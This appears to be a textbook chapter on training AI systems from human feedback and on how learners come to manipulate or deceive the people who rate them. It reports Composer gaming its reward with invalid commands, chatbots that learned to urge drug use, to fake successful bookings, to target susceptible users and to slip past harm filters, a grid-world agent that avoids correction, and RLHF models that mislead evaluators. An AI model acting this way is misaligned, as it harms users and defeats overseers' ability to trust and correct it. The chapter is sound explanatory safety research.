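### When the measured behaviour is close to the goal

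A heart or a thumbs-up is a loose sign that a reply was useful. In some applications, people's behaviour is a much closer measure of what the developer wants, and training on it has worked better.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook often test several wordings of one advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. The researchers paired these wordings and labelled the one with more clicks per view as the winner. A reward model trained on the pairs then scored AdLlama's output. Thousands of people may have seen each wording, so the labels average out much of the effect of individual whim. Keeping the image and audience fixed also removed two obvious reasons one wording might get more clicks than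 another.

In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. This estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations with AdLlama, which suggests they liked its proposals.

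The reward still differed from the goal. Jiang and colleagues note that advertisers usually want purchases, but say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They also had to penalise length because the model tended to write overly long texts. Their results don't show whether purchases rose. They also don't show whether the people who saw the advertisements were better off, since a click counts as success for the advertiser even if the reader regrets it.

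Two features of the system limited how far it could exploit clicks. The researchers trained it once, on past results, so it couldn't test new tricks on readers and learn from their responses. An advertiser also had to select each text before Facebook showed it to anyone. The experiment therefore supports a single round of training in which people choose the texts that run, but it provides little evidence about a model that keeps learning from the clicks its texts receive.

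*SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system whose measure is closer still. It ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from sales results. In a 160-day live comparison, the number of customers who bought something rose by 4.7% in one Chinese province and 8.7% in another, though the 4.7% rise only just reached statistical significance. Each salesperson made between 1.6 and 2.7 extra sales over the period.

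### Learning from users every five hours

The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, trains its programming model Composer on the behaviour of people using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it on standard tests. In live comparisons, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error.

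Frequent updates should reduce one cause of over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model stayed the same while the policy moved away from the behaviour it had learned to judge. If developers instead collect new feedback and retrain the reward model $k$ times along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

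Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up, but they hadn't tested it. On these assumptions, retraining makes up for some of the loss described by $\beta$ but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. It also can't correct a bias that users bring to every round, such as a liking for flattery.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because people trying to finish their work will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Two faults in Composer's training show how easily a reward can fail to capture what users want.

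In the first, the training program discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. If a success is worth +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0, an invalid command has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

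The second fault was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often welcome when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

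## Why a learner can gain by changing the person who gives feedback

Composer's two tricks exploited gaps in the company's scoring rules, and the company stopped them by changing the rules. An agent that learns from people can also raise its score by changing the people who give it feedback. A robot that shares a kitchen with its owner for months can affect both her hidden reward $R^H$ and her condition $c$, which were treated as given in the formula for a person's reaction, $P(x \mid \tau, R^H, c)$.

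### The path through the person

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use *causal influence diagrams* to work out what an agent could gain from such changes. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. For a can robot that learns from its owner, two paths lead from action to reward:

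$$\text{action} \to \text{result of the task} \to \text{feedback} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{person's state} \to \text{feedback} \to \text{reward}$$

A robot can earn reward from its owner's approval button in two ways. In the first, it bins a can, and she sees this and presses the button. In the second, it puts her in a good mood, and she presses the button more readily whatever it does next. She wants it to earn its reward the first way, but a standard learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two.

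Everitt and colleagues call an event an *instrumental goal* if the agent can cause it and it increases the reward the agent observes. Only events on a path from an action to a reward can meet both conditions. If the robot's actions couldn't affect the owner's state, it would have nothing to gain by trying to change her. A path doesn't prove that the robot would gain by changing her, because an arrow shows only a possible effect. The net gain depends on how much reward the robot gives up to change her and how much it gets afterwards. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that the incentive is therefore strongest for systems that can influence people easily.

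*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows how to separate the two paths. In its example, a website shows a user political or apolitical posts. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by changing her opinions. One can ask how often she would click on the political posts if she had the opinions that apolitical posts would have given her. Any difference from her actual clicks comes from the change in her opinions.

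### What an agent can change

The easiest thing to change is what the person sees. Lang and colleagues' software assistant hid its error messages from the user but did not change her standards, so she would correct her judgement if she found the error log. An agent can also change a person's mood or beliefs, for example by convincing her that plastic cups are recyclable. A change in what she wants is the hardest to reverse, because afterwards she has no reason to think anything is wrong.

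An agent can also avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward settings wrongly favour rocks, but a visit to the user's square corrects them. Other squares let the agent change the settings itself. The best plan for a standard agent is to make both objects valuable and collect both. Another type of agent judges its plans by its present settings and takes into account that new settings would change its later behaviour. Its best plan is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

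Finally, feedback can improve because different people are giving it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. The articles then seem to perform better, even if no reader has changed their mind.

Suppose that 65% of a chatbot's users approve of its honest answers. Flattery gets approval from 90% of one half of the users and 30% of the other half, or 60% overall. If the second half leaves after one round, flattery's approval rate rises to 90%, so a developer who tracks the approval rate has a reason to drive those users away. A developer who counts approvals does not, because with 100 users and two rounds, honest answers get 130 approvals and flattery gets 60 + 45 = 105.

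### Honesty and flattery over two rounds

A second example has the same user for two rounds. She approves of honest answers with probability 0.6 in each round. She is slightly less likely to approve of flattery at first, but she comes to enjoy it.

| Strategy | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A learner that counts only the present round will be honest, because honesty earns 0.6 and flattery earns 0.5. A learner that also counts the next round, with a discount factor of $\gamma$, will flatter her when $0.5 + 0.9\gamma > 0.6 + 0.6\gamma$, that is, when $\gamma$ is above one third. Agents trained on designed rewards usually have much higher discount factors, so a typical far-sighted agent would flatter her.

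Flattery wins only because it changes the user. If the first round had left her unchanged, flattery would presumably have earned 0.5 again, for a total of 1.0, and honesty would have been the better strategy. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the prediction that she will approve in the second round is already correct.

The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 is invented, and its real size depends on how easily people change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the shift persisted for 14 days. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave. Of these people, 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences, though some may have wanted to seem consistent. The results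 are compatible because the chatbots in the first study pushed people in a particular direction, whereas *PRISM-X* covered nearly two years of people's ordinary lives. Neither result shows that an agent would learn to change people if its developers simply rewarded it for approval.

### A robot that learns from frowns

The same incentive exists when the reward comes from reactions that people don't control. Suppose the can robot loses a point whenever its owner frowns. It puts one object in five in the wrong place, and she frowns at half of the mistakes she sees. If she watches all the time, the robot loses 0.1 points per object on average. It could halve this loss by making half as many mistakes, by doing half of its sorting out of her sight, or by amusing her so much that she frowns at only a quarter of the mistakes she sees. Only the first of these improves the sorting. Turning away from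 the camera is probably also much easier to learn than telling a crushed can from a crisp packet.

Rewarding a robot for its owner's smiles instead of penalising it for her frowns would remove the advantage of hiding, since an unseen robot would get no reward, but it would give the robot even more reason to amuse her. If the reward were based on error-related potentials, a robot might reduce its penalty by making the same mistake so regularly that the owner comes to expect it.

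Involuntary signals are hard for people to fake, but they may still be easy for an agent to influence. For example, a robot that charms its owner may change her involuntary signals even if she notices what it is doing.

### Can an algorithm do this without foresight?

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers a legal version of the objection that an algorithm can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions and may not look beyond the next reward. It answers that one can infer a system's intention from the aims of its designers or users or from the purpose of the product, or can ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. These tests may help a court decide who is responsible, but they don't show that a simple algorithm would learn to manipulate people.

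Krueger and colleagues tested this directly. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. They asked when algorithms learn to exploit shifts that their designers never meant them to use. They call an incentive *revealed* if an algorithm would learn to act on it given ample training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't.

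In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect", and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. Cooperating therefore resembles flattery in the two-round example, because it lowers the current reward and raises the next one. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was supposed to ignore future rewards and defect.

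With a basic learning algorithm, agents almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. An agent that happened to cooperate made its own next round easier, so it scored well and the program copied it, even though no agent planned ahead.

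Cooperation appeared even when the program selected agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit when the program compares scores. To check this, they tried Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with no selection between agents and a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its experience consisted of cooperating after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defecting after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was in any single round.

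The second test involved only prediction. The algorithm had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero in the next round and so trivial to predict. Ordinary training led the algorithm to predict 0 for both, while population-based training often led it to predict one number less accurately to make the other easier.

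Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Its users became more interested in any topic it showed them, and they visited less often if the articles didn't interest them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests further and changed the mix of users faster. Because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation, the experiment shows only that the training method can increase them. The increase appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

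To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues used *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner sacrifices reward in one round, the next occupant benefits instead. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests, although populations of ten agents with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work on the news site. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) used the same simulation and found that swapping at first slowed the change in users' interests because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommender more accurate, and interests ended up changing more.

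These experiments show that a learner can influence people without planning ahead, but they don't show how common this is in real products. It could arise when companies compare versions of a product on live users and keep the most successful one, a common practice that resembles population-based training. If a company trains a chatbot on single replies but keeps the version whose users are happiest after a month, it selects for any lasting effect on those users that makes them easier to please. Algorithms that plan ahead can learn to influence users without such selection. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulated recommender that learned to polarise users early so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably.

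### Changing people without gaining from it

An agent can also change people when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues trained recommenders on the simulated news site as if their recommendations had no effect on users' interests. Users' interests still changed, though less than with ordinary training. Even recommendations chosen at random caused some change, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender had a larger effect because it kept showing users the topics they already liked.

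Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Removing the incentive to influence something delicate makes it safe only if it is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. An owner who lives alone with one robot may have less of this protection.

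### Teaching also changes people

A tutor or therapist who never changed anyone would be useless. If the can robot teaches its owner that crisp packets don't belong in the recycling, she will frown at different things afterwards, and she may well be glad to have learned it. This lesson has the same causal diagram as flattery, so a causal path through the person can't be an objection in itself.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model for such cases, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It consists of the tuple

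$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

$S$ and $A$ are the usual states and actions. $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $\Theta$ is the set of possible cognitive states. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and under the transition function $T$ the agent's actions can change $\theta$. In Cui and colleagues' definition, the hidden reward stays constant.

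In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. If the system scores each showing by Bob's values at the time, showing them three times in a row earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, even if he became a believer, but the converted Bob would want it to show them every time. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*.

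They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a child might hate her first piano lesson and love the later ones. The mathematics can't show whether the change was an education or a corruption, so somebody has to decide whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
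|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her original objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, and may still end up changed and unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the system | It rules out improving on her natural development, and can still reward harmful influence |
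| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system must leave her development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Her present one, one step at a time | The system is less capable and may exploit quick tricks |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward changing her |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

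Scoring an agent by a person's initial evaluation can fail to prevent influence, even though the agent can't change the past. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he then hates it, rating it −10 per time step. His initial evaluation still favours the plan, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system does best under the same objective by keeping him one. Asking him again later may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has reinforced.

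Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods make this choice implicitly. They class TAMER and recommenders that maximise clicks over time as using real-time reward. Training a language model on human comparisons is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already affected them. It also resembles myopic reward if the model considers only one reply at a time.

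### Looking further ahead can help or hurt

The short-sighted learner was honest in the two-round example, but with different rewards it could flatter. Suppose flattery scored 0.7 in the first round and only 0.2 in the second, because the user stopped trusting the chatbot. A short-sighted learner would then flatter, while one that counted both rounds would be honest, since honesty's total of 1.2 is more than flattery's 0.9. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a real example. It attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored recommenders that look further ahead.

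They also prove that influencing a person can be optimal for an agent that looks far enough ahead. The theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, whom the agent can switch permanently from the first to the second. If the second allows a higher long-run average reward than any policy could earn without the switch, an agent that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the switch. This holds however much reward the agent loses at first, because the higher average eventually makes up for the loss.

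### Can influence be limited without forbidding it?

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \ge E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

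Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The rule then excludes an accepted policy if another accepted policy does better for some $\theta$ and at least as well for every other $\theta$. The crisp-packet lesson would pass if the owner would approve of it both before and after learning from it. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because the original Bob objects. But a lesson also fails if any reachable version of the person would reject it, and there may be many such versions.

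Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often recommend inaction in practice, although systems that people use every day can't avoid influencing them. They propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how the system may change her. One limit applies to conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

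$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how strongly these layers of preference conflict about what to do, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict allowed. A second limit caps how dissatisfied the person can be with what happened when they look back at the end.

The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because the converted Bob would look back with approval. The first may not protect him either, since a committed conspiracy theorist can have no inner conflict. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its further limits on how far a system may shift beliefs and preferences, which somebody has to set. Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch, and a working system would also need a way to measure these inner states.

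Developers may also deliberately influence the people who give feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to make people's choices better match the preference model that a learner assumes, such as one based on summed reward or regret. This makes the decoder more accurate if it changes only how people express their hidden reward. But if it also changes what they want, the decoder will accurately measure preferences that the developer helped to create.

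### Where influence becomes manipulation

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction between manipulation, which influences people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report notes that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

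*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes examining incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Its definition of intent, as cited in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), requires only that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Even this definition would probably exclude Krueger and colleagues' agents, which exploited an incentive without planning. Covertness is also an imperfect test, because guilt trips, an example from *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, can be manipulative even when the target can see what is happening.

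*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging real conversations with AI systems. A user who reflects on an AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her values has learned something, even if she has changed her position. So has a user who changes her mind because the AI corrected a factual mistake. The crisp-packet lesson would count as learning under these criteria. They are harder to apply to Bob, who might say that he had reflected and now saw the truth.

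Rational persuasion is easier to rule out when the reward is read from faces. A robot that clowns around to keep its owner from frowning gives her no argument to consider and no fact to check. The clowning may be harmless, and she may enjoy it. But her better mood is not evidence that the robot has become better at recycling, and a learning system that treats it as evidence will reinforce the clowning.

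## Experiments in which models learned to influence their feedback

Agents trained on people's judgements have learned to mislead those people even in simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips of simulated robots. OpenAI described one failure in a blog post about the work. A robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

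The hand's movements misled the evaluators but didn't change their idea of a good grasp. This didn't require planning, because if a few random movements happened to look like a grasp, the evaluators would have preferred them and training would have made them more common.

A chatbot has more ways to influence its feedback. It can use clues in users' messages to tell them what they want to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot trains repeatedly on its users' approval.

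### A loop of conversations and ratings

The users in these experiments were language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, most of them a message from an imaginary user with a problem or a request. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replied to a fresh sample of users, for one or two turns each.
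2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. If it gave 8 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30%, the score was 8.3.
3. The program labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down". Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second.

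The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising, and the researchers examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

The algorithm suits this kind of data because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually has only one reply to each message, and some replies have no rating. In preliminary experiments, a simpler method that trained the model to imitate only the best conversations gave similar results, though the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

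### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected approval and good advice to come apart.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do | What happened to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage it | The ratings misrepresented her interests |
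| Booking | Wants a ticket, a room or a table, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk her out of booking | It deceived her |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good mood after trying it | Leave out the risks and nudge her towards it | It changed what she did |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals her views | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view | The ratings misrepresented the quality of the answer |

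Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every conversation, though it behaved badly in some about advice and tended fairly strongly to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and grew more extreme as it continued. The trained chatbot encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a food critic's visit. It told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner when the restaurant's system had returned an error. It suggested to a transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't matter much. The researchers repeated the experiments with three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and these also learned to exploit the feedback.

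In therapy talk, the users were instructed to reward support for their harmful plans, and they did so in the first round as well as the last. The chatbot did not make them easier to please. Their ratings measured how much they wanted permission, but training used the ratings as a measure of good advice. Partly for this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values.

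The booking setting is a clearer case of deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll (2024) points out that everyone is vulnerable here, because no user can see the messages between the chatbot and the booking tool. A sensible user who wants an honest assistant will still give a thumbs up for a dinner that she believes is booked. She will find out at the restaurant that it wasn't, after the chatbot has learned from her rating.

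The advice setting comes closest to a case in which an agent earns approval by changing the person's state. The chatbot's reply affects what the user does, her action affects her mood, and her mood affects how she rates the rest of the conversation. But the researchers designed the simulation so that a patient who skipped her medicine always came back delighted, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

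### Treating 2% of users differently

At first, every simulated user in therapy talk rewarded harmful support. Real users vary, and many people with a drinking problem would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into a susceptible group, who rewarded support for their harmful plans, and a larger group who rewarded appropriate advice. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, similar to the memory some commercial chatbots keep. The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

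When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to give them harmful advice, while it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo send the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger to the Mateo whose profile described him as open to feedback about it. The other Mateo was described as believing that the chatbot was infallible, and it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

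A made-up set of ratings shows why training would produce this split. Suppose that susceptible users rate harmful support at 9 and sound advice at 3, while the others rate them at 2 and 8. With 2% of users susceptible, the average ratings are

$$\text{sound advice for all: } 0.02(3)+0.98(8)=7.90 \qquad \text{split: } 0.02(9)+0.98(8)=8.02$$

The split scores higher, so an optimiser that can distinguish the groups will find it. The gain is only 0.12 points, so a developer watching the average rating would see nothing unusual.

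If the chatbot isn't sure which group a user belongs to, harmful support earns more reward on average than sound advice only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a certain phrase appears in the messages of 90% of them and 1% of the others. A user who writes the phrase is susceptible with probability $0.018/(0.018+0.0098)$, or about 65%, so harmful support earns more on average. About a third of the users who receive it will have wanted sound advice. If the phrase appeared in the messages of 5% of the others, the probability would fall to 27%, and sound advice would earn more.

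A chatbot can also learn to identify susceptible users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible and the researchers varied how the groups differed. In one version, susceptible users liked red things and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than it had learned to exploit gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. When the two groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot had to rely on what they wrote next and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

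The preprint *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) added that the effect showed little sign of weakening when the susceptible group was smaller than 2%. The published paper claims only the 2% result.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

In the first of two attempts to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This made little difference to the harmful replies, even when three quarters of the data were such examples.

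The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version they tried solved the problem. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to discourage people from booking at all. For example, it told a user who wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles that subtitles can be tiring and that she might try a shorter film first. The judge rarely flagged such replies, although its instructions described hiding errors from users as a form of deception. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after a filter removes one form of manipulation.

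In therapy talk, the chatbot became harmful even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations. A blog post by the same researchers, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, offers an explanation. Suppose the judge scores harm from 1 to 5 and removes everything above 2. Among the conversations that remain, susceptible users may still prefer a reply that scores 1.8 to one that scores 1.2. Training then pushes the chatbot towards more supportive replies, and its replies can eventually score above 2. By the end of training, the judge was removing almost all of the therapy conversations.

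The researchers then gave the trained chatbots three standard tests, on which lower scores are better. The first measures how much a chatbot's answers to quiz questions shift when the user states an opinion. The second measures whether the chatbot's comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics depend on whether the user likes the work. The third measures how often it produces toxic text.

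| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

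The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the original, and the booking chatbot's scores didn't change. With the added safety data, the therapy chatbot got the best quiz and toxicity scores in the table but still gave harmful advice. These tests contain no profiles of dependent users and no broken booking tools, so they don't trigger the behaviour learned in training. The researchers expected that adding a susceptible user's profile to each test question would reveal much more, but they hadn't tried this when they published the blog post. A developer who didn't know the relevant trait, which in one experiment was a fondness for red, would also have to guess it.

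Williams and colleagues asked trained chatbots to write down their reasoning before answering, which the chatbots hadn't done during training. A few stated that they were exploiting the user. Far more often, they described the harmful advice as good for the user. In one prompt, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right" and recommended the drug. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an admitted intention to manipulate would miss most of these cases.

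### How much simulated users can prove

The main objection to these experiments is that all the users were simulated. The researchers decided what those users would reward, so they assumed that harmful support would earn high ratings. They reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback, since 2% was enough in the experiments. They think some people probably do, because people enjoy agreement, judge advice before seeing its consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may even reward harmful replies on purpose.

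This reply answers the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users, but the result also requires the minority's feedback to be consistent, plentiful and linked to something the chatbot can detect. The simulated users rated every reply and nearly always followed the same rule. Real feedback is much sparser. If users react to one message in a thousand, as they did with hearts on Meta's chatbot, and 2% of the reactions come from susceptible people, then 100 million messages would receive 2,000 reactions from that group, mixed with hearts that only mean goodbye. The blog post argues that the number of such examples may matter more than their share. If so, large companies have the most reason to worry, because even a tiny minority of their users produces a lot of data.

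Other features of the simulation probably made the harmful behaviour easier to learn. The booking tool failed every time, so the chatbot had constant practice at hiding failures. In three of the four settings, the chatbot started from the same model that rated its replies, so some of the learned behaviour may exploit quirks of that model that people don't share. The chatbots were also small models from 2024. A larger model might identify susceptible users more accurately, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

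The conversations were too short to test slow changes in a person. In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Their results therefore show that a chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses users already have, but provide little evidence about whether it would learn to create new ones over weeks or months.

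The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with real users because it would have been expensive, and it might have been unethical to give people with addictions a chatbot that was learning to encourage their addictions. Instead, they cite a study that tested people on less dangerous tasks.

### Answers that convince people who can't check them

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a language model's answers from before and after it was trained on rewards meant to reflect human judgement. The model had two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing computer programs. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with the correct ones.

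After training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. If half of all answers are wrong, a 24-point increase raises the approval rate by 12 points even if the number of correct answers stays the same.

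The trained model defended wrong answers about the passage with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Some of its faulty programs passed the simple checks that evaluators were likely to run, and its code became harder to read. The model deceived the evaluators rather than changing their preferences, since they still wanted correct answers. This resembles the robot hand case, but drawing lines on the scene could not fix it, and evaluators would need more time or better tools.

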